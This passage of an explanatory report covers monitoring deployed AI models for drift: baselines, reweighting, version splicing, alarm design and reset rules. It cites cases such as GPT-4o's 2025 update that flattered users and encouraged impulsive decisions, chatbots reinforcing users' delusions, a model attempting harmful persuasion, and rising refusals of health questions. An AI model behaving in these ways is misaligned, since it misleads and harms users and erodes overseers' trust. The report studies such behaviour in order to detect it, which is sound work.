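Anthropic's June report contains a split of this kind, although it compares products instead of periods. On a five-point scale, Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same type of output, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. Without the split, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to one cause.

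### New groups and missing traits

Reweighting cannot handle a group that was absent from the baseline. OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records to ChatGPT on 23 July 2026 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). A monitor whose baseline ended in June has no refusal rate for questions about connected records. Weighting by the old mix would give these questions zero weight and hide any problem with them, while weighting by the current mix would require a baseline rate that does not exist.

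When the inputs from two periods only partly overlap, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the periods on a shared distribution of inputs. Suppose current requests are 50% coding, 30% ordinary health questions and 20% questions about connected records. The model still refuses 2% of coding requests and 10% of ordinary health questions, and it refuses 15% of the new questions. The overall refusal rate is 7.0%, up from 4.4%. Within the two old topics, coding now makes up 62.5% of requests and health 37.5%, and the refusal rate is 5.0%. Of the 2.6-point rise, 0.6 points come from the change in the old topics' shares, none from behaviour on those topics, and 2.0 from the new questions. We can't know whether the older model would also have refused 15% of the new questions unless someone can still run it.

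A second problem is that users may differ in ways the monitor does not record. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) explains that the usual method assumes outcomes stay the same for people with the same recorded traits. Suppose the model refuses 4% of general health questions and 20% of questions about drug doses, and that dose questions rise from 37.5% to 50% of the health topic. The refusal rate for health then rises from 10% to 12%, although the model has not changed. A monitor that records only the topic "health" will report a behaviour effect of +0.6 points when it weights topics by the old mix.

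Experience with the product may be one such trait. In Anthropic's February sample, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task and about 4 after further controls for model, use case and country. If the share of experienced users fell from 60% to 40%, a 3-point gap would lower the success rate by 0.6 points even after reweighting by task. However, Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, and people who found it unhelpful may have left before reaching six months.

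Recording more traits helps only up to a point, because the groups become too small to measure precisely. OpenAI's classifier has 23 topic labels. Combining them with three purposes and four subscription plans gives 276 groups, so a sample of 10,000 requests would average about 36 per group. In a group of that size, a refusal rate of 10% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The groups may also contain errors. A separate study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. On 194 hand-labelled conversations, its classifier for work, coursework and personal use had a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The classifier for the user's intent had a kappa of only 0.55, and just 35% of the conversations it labelled "expressing" belonged in that category.

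Such errors make part of the mix effect look like a change in the model. In the refusal example, suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of requests in each direction between coding and health. When the true mix moves from 70/30 to 50/50 and the model stays the same, the apparent refusal rate rises from 2.4% to 2.8% for coding and from 8.4% to 9.2% for health, because each label now contains a larger share of health questions. Weighting these rates by the old mix of labels would attribute about 0.6 points of the 1.6-point rise to the model.

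### Probe sets and rolling baselines

A probe set removes the mix effect because its prompts are fixed. But those prompts can become less like real use over time, and they may not have resembled it in the first place. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compared Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, with OpenAI's global data. Writing made up 38% of work conversations in WildChat and 40% in OpenAI's data. Among conversations unrelated to work, self-expression made up 41% in WildChat and 11% in OpenAI's data. Some of that gap may reflect differences between Australia and the rest of the world, but a tester who drew a random probe set from WildChat could still end up with far too many self-expression prompts.

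The tester can correct for changes in topic shares by scoring each topic in the probe set separately and weighting the scores by each topic's share of current traffic. The prompts stay fixed, and only the weights change with usage. This does not correct for differences within a topic, so if real health questions are longer or vaguer than the test questions, the weighted score will still be misleading.

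A rolling baseline adapts to new users automatically, but it also adapts to changes in the model. The overall refusal rate could rise from 4.4% to 6.0% because the mix moved to 50/50, or because the mix stayed the same and refusals of health questions rose from 10% to about 15.3%. The first case may need no response, but the second could leave many people without an answer about their health. A 30-day rolling baseline would absorb a sudden rise of either kind within a month, and a fixed baseline for the overall rate cannot distinguish the two.

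One solution is to update only the weights. The monitor keeps each topic's refusal rate from the baseline month and calculates what the overall rate would be with today's mix, Σw′r. Subtracting this from the observed rate gives the behaviour effect with current weights. In the first case, the expected rate is 6.0% and the anomaly is zero. In the second, the expected rate is still 4.4% and the anomaly is +1.6 points, no matter how long ago the change happened.

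### Users who adapt to the model

All these methods treat the mix and the model's behaviour as separate, but users respond to the model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this in an online experiment with 1,893 participants. Each person saw a target image and tried at least ten times to reproduce it by writing prompts for an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or a version of its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which.

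People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues later ran both groups' prompts on both generators at the same time. The table shows how much closer the images came to the target, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, compared with DALL-E 2 running the prompts written for it:

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
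|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

With the old prompts held fixed, the new model accounts for 0.0084 of the total gain of 0.0164, or 51%. Jahani and colleagues report this split and attribute the rest to users adapting their prompts. With the new prompts held fixed instead, the new model accounts for 0.0144, or 88%. On the old model, the new prompts added only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. Longer prompts apparently help only when the model can use the detail, so much of the gain depends on having both the new model and the new prompts.

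In the refusal example, the choice of weights changed the behaviour effect by only 0.2 points out of about 1.4, but here it changes the model's share of the improvement from half to nearly nine-tenths. The experiment covered one task, one change of model and less than half an hour per person, so the figures may be very different for text or over several months. Outside an experiment, new people also join while existing users are adapting.

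The mix of requests can change even if no one joins or leaves. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Reweighting by age or country would not account for this, because each person stays in the same group while asking for different things.

Users may also stop making requests that the model handles badly. Suppose that the refusal rate for health questions rises from 10% to 20%, while the rate for coding requests stays at 2%. Many people then stop asking about health, and its share of requests falls from 30% to 10%. The overall refusal rate falls from 4.4% to 3.8%, which looks like an improvement. With the old mix of requests, the behaviour effect is +3.0 percentage points and the mix effect is −3.6. With the current mix, the behaviour effect is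 only +1.0, because most of the people the change affected no longer appear in the data.

Price indices have a similar problem when shoppers buy less of whatever has become expensive. A Paasche index uses the smaller quantities they buy after the price increase, so it gives those goods less weight. If the aim is to detect harm to users, the old mix of users is probably the better choice in such a case, since it still counts the people who left.

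Kitagawa's formula shows how much the mix changed but not why. The timing of a change can suggest a cause. OpenAI says that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after it released a new image model in April 2026, which suggests that the product changed what people asked for. A company can get stronger evidence by randomly withholding an update from some users and comparing the mix of requests in the two groups. If health questions still make up 30% of requests in the held-back group but only 10% among users who received the update, the update probably caused the difference.

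## When the model version changes

Users' habits usually shift over weeks or months, but a provider can replace a model overnight. Unlike a steady warming trend, the resulting jump in scores is little use for predicting the next change. Providers don't always announce the date, so outsiders sometimes have to infer it from the scores.

A release can also move different behaviours by different amounts. For behaviour j, the jump is

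J(j) = μ(new, j) − μ(old, j)

where μ is the version's average score. Suppose a new version gains 5 points on coding, loses 10 on following format instructions and answers medical questions as before. The average of the three scores falls by less than 2 points, which describes none of them.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, on the same prompts. The most widely reported result came from asking the models whether a number is prime. On 500 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

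The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. The March version listed possible divisors but did not check them. In their view, the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not.

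Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. On the enlarged test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about chance. If the results for primes stayed the same, the March version must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly, which is better than always guessing "prime". The disagreement may come from the choice of composites, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30, which are the easiest to recognise as composite.

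Another result suggests that the June version no longer reasoned step by step when given the usual request to do so, though it may still have been able to. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count happy numbers, which eventually reach 1 if repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June. On the prime numbers, its average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4.

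The distinction between ability and behaviour matters for choosing a remedy, but changes in either count as drift. Narayanan and Kapoor note that users build prompts and software around a model's behaviour, so a change in behaviour can break a product even when the ability remains. In the coding test, for example, Chen and colleagues asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around it, so far fewer replies would run as delivered. With the marks removed, the June code was better than the March code.

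| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on primes and composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removing formatting | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Correct answers from a search agent built on the model | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Accuracy on a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

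The search agent did better in June partly because the March version had often replied in a format the agent could not read. The jumps between the March and June records range from −75 points to +37, so no single correction could join them. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

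Even a single score can hide changes in both directions. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by 4.2 points between the March and June versions, but 12.2% of the answers changed. If every changed answer switched between right and wrong, 8.2% of the answers became wrong and 4.0% became right. A hospital that had checked the March version's answers to particular questions would need to check the June version's answers too.

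Chen and colleagues also measured how often opinions changed when the same version was run twice. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different opinions on 27% of the survey questions. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of its opinions, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%. The difference between versions was therefore much larger than chance variation, at least on this test.

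### One name, two months apart

OpenAI gave the March and June versions separate names, but a provider can also change the model without changing the name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) examined how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders looked for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

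An October 2025 test of GPT-5, accessed through the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", used the same 14 openings as a benchmark run from August. The model's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the helpful ones outweighed the harmful ones by a similar factor.

GPT-4o served as a concurrent control. Its scores under its own name stayed roughly level over the same two months, so a change in the simulated user or the grader is an unlikely explanation. The control was imperfect because GPT-4o showed so few helpful behaviours that its score for them could hardly have fallen.

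The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. An AI model graded both periods, while people graded only the October conversations. The human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, but by a ratio of 2.6 to one. Each version had only 14 conversations, and Kaplan notes that neither this study nor the one by Chen and colleagues reports the smallest change it could have detected.

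OpenAI states in its documentation that the name refers to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so it had not broken a promise. A researcher who records only that name cannot tell which version produced a result, and needs to record the date as well.

Products that share a model name can also behave differently. For GPT-4o, Kirgis and colleagues measured a harmful-behaviour score of 12.7 through the developer interface and 7.4 in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI presents the two models as the same. Switching a monitor from the developer interface to the app would therefore show a large improvement even if no new version had been released.

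The same problem arose in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. The available version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice while the researchers were designing their test. The May version attempted harmful persuasion very often on extreme topics. In some categories, including physical violence, the June version's rate was about 50 percentage points lower. Compared with the May version, the June version appears to show great progress. Comparing it with the March version would show how much of that progress only reversed a recent decline.

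### Drift under a pinned version

Even a pinned version, which the provider promises not to alter, can drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found such drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by asking it matched questions in June and August 2026 and measuring its biases on a scale from −1 to +1.

The effect of the order of the options roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of asking whether the model opposed an action instead of approving it stayed at −0.273. The drop was measured on only 11 groups of questions, but two larger comparisons also found drops of 41 to 48%. For comparison, when the researchers sent Claude models identical prompts two to four weeks apart, 97.5 to 98.8% of the answers agreed.

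The model's use of reasoning changed more. With low effort requested, it wrote an average of 279 characters of reasoning in June and none in August. It also began refusing two dilemmas about animals that it had previously answered. The paper reports finding no notice of these changes from Anthropic and being unable to establish which part of the serving software caused them.

In the same investigation, an earlier set of answers came through command-line programs, which add their own instructions to each prompt, and a later set came directly from the developer interface. For Sonnet 4.6, the order effect differed by 0.057 between the sets. Without repeating the measurement, the researchers would have attributed this difference to the added instructions. Repeating it through one route showed that the passage of time accounted for 0.091. The remaining 0.034 went in the opposite direction and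 could have been chance.

The paper recommends repeating part of an old dataset under the original conditions before combining it with new data. This check works even when nobody has announced a change. If the repeated answers match the old ones about as often as ordinary repeats match each other, the old and new data can be merged. Otherwise, researchers should report the size of the difference in their results.

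### What the developers compared

Developers can usually run the old and new versions side by side before a release, so they have better baselines than outsiders have. Their own accounts of failures show that this comparison is not always enough.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and more likely to encourage anger and impulsive decisions. Before the release, the company had run a broad set of tests and an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. The results of both looked good, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers thought the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI trusted the measurements. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

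The A/B test was a concurrent control, which is the right design for isolating the effect of an update. It failed because it measured, in effect, whether users liked the replies, and people tend to like flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, so comparing the update with an older version or with the first release of GPT-4o would have missed it too. A fixed set of prompts that invite flattery, scored on both versions, could have caught it.

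OpenAI also says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The finished version therefore needs testing too, even if each change has already been tested against the old model.

The quality of Claude's replies dropped in August and September 2025 without a change of model version. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected lower-quality replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic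 said its evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The faults were hard to see in an average because they affected only some requests. The routing fault reached 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. A 20-point drop in the success rate of affected requests would have lowered the overall rate by 3.2 points in that hour, but by only 0.2 points in a week when the fault reached 1% of requests.

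A rolling baseline would have made detection harder. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's statement that one fault began on 5 August and grew worse from 29 August. By then, a 30-day rolling baseline would have included 24 days with the fault. A baseline from July would have excluded the fault, but a drop of 0.2 points would still have been far too small for most tests to detect.

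Comparing groups of servers at the same time would probably have worked better. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, so it could send the same prompts to each and look for differences. A fault confined to one group of servers would then appear at nearly its full size. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know which server answered.

The three Claude Code changes of spring 2026 did not affect the developer interface. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning because the program seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. The changes overlapped and affected different users, so at first they looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline.

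Anthropic reduced the reasoning on 4 March and restored it on 7 April, according to gu-log (2026). By 3 April, a 30-day rolling baseline would have contained only days with reduced reasoning, so the restoration would have looked like an improvement. A fixed baseline from February would have shown it as a return to normal, provided the tests were sensitive to the amount of reasoning.

Resetting the baseline would have been risky as well. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the same day it added the instruction to write less, which hurt coding quality. A baseline started that day would have included the fault in its first days. Comparing Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with Opus 4.6 a week earlier would have measured the combined effect of the new model and the new instruction. Running both models through the developer interface, with the same test software, would have isolated the effect of the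 model.

### Keep, reset or splice

When a new version arrives, a monitor can keep the old reference, reset it or splice the two records. Suppose version A scored 70% in its first month but now scores 68%, and the provider is about to replace it with version B.

Keeping the old reference means comparing B with A's first month. This shows how much the product has changed since the beginning, but it can hide a fault in a better model. If B starts at 73% and a fault later lowers it to 71%, the anomaly is still +1 point.

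Resetting means using B's first month as the new baseline. The fault then appears as an anomaly of −2 points. However, the monitor has no complete baseline during that month, and the anomalies no longer show the jump from A to B. A reset therefore works well for monitoring B but poorly for judging whether its release was an improvement. If B had started at 60%, 60% would have become the baseline.

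Splicing means running both versions on the same prompts, with the same settings and grader, while both are available. The difference between their scores is the link. The change since the start is then

total change = changes within each version + links between versions

If the prompts and grader stay the same, splicing doesn't change the total. A's decline of 2 points, the jump of 5 and B's decline of 2 add up to +1, the same as the difference between 71% and 70%. A splice is necessary when the test changes along with the model.

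Suppose the tester replaces the old prompts with harder ones just before B arrives. On the new prompts, A scores 58% and B scores 63%, and B later falls to 61%. The spliced total is still −2 + 5 − 2 = +1, whereas comparing 61% with the original 70% would suggest a loss of 9 points. Splicing assumes that B's 5-point advantage would be the same on the old prompts, which the tester can check if both versions are still available to answer them.

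The 5-point link between model versions has to stay in the total because it is a real change for users, unlike the jump from a new thermometer, which climatologists remove. Only the 10-point drop caused by the harder prompts should be removed.

How precise a link is depends on how often the two versions get different results. If exactly one of them succeeds on a share d of the prompts, and their overall scores are close, the standard error of the link is about

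SE = √(d/m)

where m is the number of prompts. With d = 10% and 1,000 prompts, it is 1 percentage point. The GPT-4 results suggest measuring a separate link for each important behaviour, and this is expensive. If the tester divides the 1,000 prompts among ten behaviours, the standard error of each link is 3.2 points.

There may be little time to measure a link between the old and new versions. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. Google withdrew the early Gemini 2.5 Pro versions as it released new ones. When a provider changes a model without notice, the two versions may never be available at the same time.

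### Six releases, each slightly worse

The simplest check at a release is to compare the new version with the one it replaces. Suppose a company blocks an update only if it scores at least 3 points worse than its predecessor, because its test cannot reliably resolve smaller differences. The first version scores 80%, and each of the next six releases is 2 points worse. Ignoring noise, all six pass:

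| Release | Score | Change from the previous version | Change from the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 76% | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | 74% | −2 | −6 |
| 4 | 72% | −2 | −8 |
| 5 | 70% | −2 | −10 |
| 6 | 68% | −2 | −12 |

The product has lost 12 points without failing any check. A comparison with the first version would have blocked the second release. A rolling baseline has the same weakness with slow drift, except that its steps are days instead of releases.

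Noise makes the outcome less certain but does not remove the problem. If each comparison has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, a release that is actually 2 points worse than the one before has a 16% chance of measuring at least 3 points worse. All six releases would pass about 35% of the time. If each release were compared with the first version instead, the second would have an 84% chance of failing the check, and the third would almost certainly fail.

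Six releases is a realistic number, since OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Providers are unlikely to let a well-known coding score fall six times in a row, because they watch it and try to raise it. A steady decline is more plausible in a behaviour that nobody measures closely, such as sycophancy before April 2025.

If the company tightened the threshold to block any release that measured 1 point worse, it would also block about 16% of releases that had not changed. A better approach is to limit the total loss since an approved version. With a limit of 3 points, a first release that is 2 points worse leaves room for a further loss of only 1 point.

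The company could also add up the measured differences instead of only recording that each release passed. Six differences of about −2 points each give an estimated total of −12, with a standard error of 2.4 points. That is strong evidence of a decline, although none of the six differences would have been convincing alone.

### How errors grow along a chain

Adding up links also adds up their errors. For independent errors with standard errors s₁ to sₙ, the standard error of the total is

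SE(total) = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If nine links each have an error of 1 point, the chain's total error is √9 = 3 points. The smallest change the chain could reliably detect is 2.8 times that error, or 8.4 points, compared with 2.8 points for a single link. To bring the total error down to 1 point, every link would need nine times as many prompts.

The errors grow in this way only if the tester measures each link afresh. Suppose version B scores 1 point too high by chance on one run. If the tester uses that run to compare B with A and also to compare C with B, the first link is 1 point too high and the second is 1 point too low, so the errors cancel. This is another advantage of keeping some prompts unchanged. But a reused score cannot reveal any drift in B between its release and its replacement.

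Systematic errors grow faster than random ones. Suppose the grader slightly prefers the style of newer models and gives each new version half a point too much. After nine releases, the total is 4.5 points too high. Using more prompts will not reduce this error, because every measurement contains the same bias. If quality fell by half a point at each release, the chain would show no change.

A tester could shorten the chain by comparing every third version, which replaces nine links with three. Versions further apart will probably differ on more prompts, so each link is noisier. If they differ on 20% of 1,000 prompts instead of 10%, the standard error is 1.4 points for each link and 2.4 points for the total, compared with a total of 3 points for nine links. Comparing the first version directly with the tenth would be better still, with a standard error of only 1.7 points even if the two differed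 on 30% of the prompts.

Comparing the current version directly with the first requires either the first version or its saved replies to prompts that are still in use. With saved replies, the current grader can score both versions, and the tester does not have to trust a chain of old comparisons between successive versions. A direct comparison also works when that chain has a gap. If the provider retires the fourth version before anyone has run it alongside the fifth, the chain cannot connect the first version to the current one, even if the other eight links are precise.

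## Keeping two baselines and deciding when to reset them

A recent baseline can miss a slow decline in a model, and an old one can miss a new fault, so no single baseline catches every change. Climatologists had a similar conflict between recent and old baselines, and the WMO settled it by keeping both. Teams that monitor models can do the same, but they need rules for reading the results together and for replacing a baseline.

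### Why WMO calculates two normals

Temperature now has a clear trend, so a normal predicts best when weather services update it as often as possible. For someone planning for 2017, the 1981–2010 average was a much better guide than the 1961–1990 average. But a benchmark for long-term change works best when it stays fixed. WMO therefore decided that its members should calculate both the standard normal and the 1961–1990 normal where they have the data.

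By this reasoning, the standard normal should move every year instead of every ten. WMO agrees that yearly updates would give the best predictions, but considers them impractical for many countries. Updating every ten years instead loses fairly little accuracy. The middle of 1991–2020 is 15.5 years before 2021 and 24.5 years before 2030, so this normal is 20 years out of date on average while in use. A thirty-year average recomputed every year would always be 15.5 years out of date. At Switzerland's warming rate of almost 0.5°C per decade, yearly updates would reduce an average error of about 1°C by only 0.2°C, because most of the delay comes from the length of the window.

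The practical objection to frequent recalculation hardly applies to AI models, because a computer can recompute a thirty-day average every morning. The expensive part is running the prompts and grading the responses.

WMO also recommends that weather services use the standard normal for station reports, monthly anomaly maps and seasonal forecasts, and the 1961–1990 normal for tracking climate change, usually across whole regions. Some countries can report anomalies against any reference period a user chooses, and WMO wants them to keep doing so, with the standard normal as the main reference.

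### Telling readers which normal applies

WMO strongly recommends that every climate product prominently state the exact normal it uses. When the standard normal changes, weather services should publish an explanatory note for users. Some also issue a press release and brief their own staff.

Stockholm University expected the move to the 1991–2020 normal to confuse people who follow the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. That goal refers to warming since 1850–1900, and the new normal is about 0.8°C warmer than that period. A year 0.7°C above the new normal is therefore 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 level, but someone who saw only the 0.7°C might think the world was less than halfway to the limit.

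A report on a model needs the same kind of label. For example, "54%, down 6 points from the release month and up 1 point from the previous 28 days" shows that the model has declined since release, but not recently.

### Three comparisons for a deployed model

The equivalent of WMO's system for a deployed model is a fixed reference from the time of release and a rolling window of live traffic. Teams can also add a concurrent control where one exists.

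The fixed reference is the first month's scores on a probe set and results for each topic in live traffic. AWS advises operators to take their baseline from early production data, because actual performance may differ from the release criteria. Suppose a company requires a score of 55% before release and the model then averages 60% in service. A later score of 56% still meets the criterion but is four points below the model's early average.

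The rolling baseline is the average of the previous 28 days, which contain four of each weekday. The alarm thresholds can come from a longer record. Australia, for example, calculates the fifth and tenth percentiles of rainfall from its entire record since 1900, because thirty years rarely give a stable estimate of the fifth percentile. A monitor could average the last 28 days but estimate normal day-to-day variation from a longer period, so that one bad week would not widen the thresholds much.

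The monitor should compare both the probe set and live traffic against each baseline. If it used the fixed baseline only for the probe set and the rolling one only for live traffic, a difference between the results could come from the data instead of the baselines.

A control can also help set a provisional baseline in the first weeks of a new version, before there is a full month of data. WMO notes that even a short weather record is useful when climatologists combine it with anomalies from longer-running stations nearby. Suppose a new version averages 72% on users' requests in its first week, and an older version scores 65% on the same requests, one point above its usual 64%. The week's requests were probably a little easier than usual, so 71% is a better baseline than 72%, assuming easier requests raise both scores equally.

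### Reading the alarms together

The table below covers one series of scores. A fixed alarm means the score differs from its level at release, and a rolling alarm means it differs from its level over the previous 28 days. A control alarm means the gap between the model and the control has changed since release.

| Fixed | Rolling | Control | Likely explanation | Causes the pattern cannot tell apart |
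|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | No detectable change | A stable model; drift below the noise floor; changes that cancel out |
| Alarm | – | Alarm | An old or gradual change in the model | Accumulated slow drift; an old jump that the rolling baseline has absorbed |
| Alarm | – | – | An old or gradual change that also affected the control | Harder requests; a stricter grader; a fault in shared software |
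| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | A recent jump in the model | A new version; a changed setting; a temporary fault |
| Alarm | Alarm | – | A recent jump that also affected the control | A new grader; a sudden change in requests; a shared outage |
| – | Alarm | – | A return to the level at release | A repaired model; the reversal of a grading change |
| – | Alarm | Alarm | A recent change that cancels an older one | A decline in the model after grading became more lenient; stricter grading after the model improved |
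| – | – | Alarm | A change in the control, or gradual changes that cancel out in the model's score | An outdated control; a decline in the model that easier requests hide |

Alarm history can separate some of these causes. In the earlier worked example, a lasting 4-point jump set off all the alarms at first, but the expected rolling anomaly fell below the threshold after about a week. If only the fixed and control alarms are active now, an earlier burst of rolling alarms suggests an old jump, and the absence of such a burst suggests slow drift. The monitor therefore needs to save each alarm's start and stop dates.

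When only the rolling baseline triggers an alarm, the model may still be performing below its original level. For example, if a score rises by 2 points after release and later falls by 4, it ends up 2 points below where it started. With a threshold of 3 points, comparing the score with the fixed baseline won't trigger an alarm, but comparing it with the rolling baseline probably will.

Further tests can narrow down the cause. Re-scoring stored replies shows whether the grader has changed, and reweighting requests by topic shows how much of the shift comes from changes in what users ask about. None of the patterns shows whether a change is harmful, because improvements also set off alarms.

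### Rules for resetting the fixed reference

A rolling baseline updates itself, so the decision to reset concerns the fixed reference. WMO's advice on joining station records and announcing new normals suggests some rules for models, although nobody appears to have tested them on AI systems:

1. Reset only for a reason on a list written in advance. Good reasons include a new model version, a grader that is no longer available and a fault in the reference month. An alarm that won't stop is not enough, because the model may really be worse.
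2. Continue the old series for an overlap. If only the reference changes, this costs almost nothing, because the monitor can compare the same scores with both references. If the prompts or the grader change, the tester has to run the old and new tests side by side, perhaps for a month.
3. Wait until the new reference period is complete, and check it for known faults.
4. Record the date, the cause and the person who made the decision. Also record the model version, settings, prompts and grader. WMO asks for similar details with each normal, including changes at the station and even the hours that count as one day.
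5. Publish past anomalies against both references.

The last rule requires only one subtraction:

a_new(t) = a_old(t) − (B_new − B_old)

Suppose the release reference is 60% and the new reference is 54%:

| Month | Score | Anomaly against the release reference | Anomaly against the new reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 57% | −3 | +3 |
| June | 54% | −6 | 0 |
| September | 52% | −8 | −2 |

March changes from a bad month to a good one even though its score stays the same. With both columns, a reader can see that the reference moved and that the model has lost eight points since release.

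A reset should not change absolute safety limits. For the medical assistant in the earlier example, the limit of 0.15% is 0.05 percentage points above the release rate. After the baseline is reset to 0.14%, the limit is only 0.01 points above it. An operator who kept the old margin of 0.05 points would raise the limit to 0.19%.

The WMO updates its standard normal on a schedule, regardless of recent temperatures, so no one can choose a convenient moment to reset it. A company could similarly update a secondary reference every quarter, but the release reference should not move on a schedule.

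### Cost and false alarms

Cost is a common objection to monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Several participants said monitoring was expensive, especially for AI agents doing long tasks, and some suggested that organisations might therefore avoid it.

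A second baseline adds little work because it uses the same scores, but a control requires more prompts. If a tester asks 400 prompts a day, running a control every day doubles the weekly total from 2,800 to 5,600. Running it once a week adds only 14%, but it gives a noisier comparison and may delay the discovery of a fault by several days.

More comparisons also produce more false alarms. In the worked example, noise alone set off the rolling alarm about once in 630 days. With a fixed baseline added, noise set off at least one of the two alarms about once in 480 days. The increase is small because both alarms use today's score, so they usually go off together. Adding a control with the same false-alarm rate as the rolling alarm could raise the overall rate to once in 270 days at worst.

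Raising the thresholds by a tenth, from 3 points to 3.3 for the fixed and rolling alarms, would more than make up for this, but the chance that either baseline catches a 4-point jump on the first day would fall from 84% to about 75%. The number of behaviours monitored affects false alarms more than the number of baselines does. Monitoring ten unrelated behaviours with the original thresholds could produce a false alarm every 27 days.

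It would make sense for the operator to follow a rolling-baseline alarm with a same-day check and a fixed-baseline alarm with a broader review. Waiting for both alarms before acting would miss slow drift.

### Choosing a baseline after the fact

An operator with several baselines can pick the one that makes the latest result look best. Suppose a model has not changed and its daily scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The lowest monthly average of the past year will be about 0.4 points below the true average, the lowest weekly average about 1.3 points below, and the lowest daily score about 4.4 points below. An operator who may choose any day as the baseline can almost always report an improvement.

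Real faults give an operator even more room to choose a favorable baseline. In the reset example, September's score of 52% was eight points below the release reference. If a bug had lowered August's score to 49%, the operator could accurately report a three-point gain since August.

The best protection is to choose the baseline before seeing the results. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers must choose a baseline deliberately and state it clearly, because it affects their findings. In their procedure, researchers define the purpose of the analysis before choosing the baseline, the reference period and the threshold. A company could publish its choices in advance, give an outside party a dated copy and include the comparison with the release baseline in every report.

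A team sometimes has a good reason to change the baseline later, such as discovering a bug in the reference month. Publishing the anomalies against both the old and new baselines lets readers judge how much the correction matters.

These rules still depend on honest records. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance. The participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A permanent public comparison with the model's performance at release creates that pressure, and a company could respond by tuning its model to the probe set while the service gets worse. An outside tester with private prompts would make this harder, and live traffic provides a second check.

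### What official texts ask for

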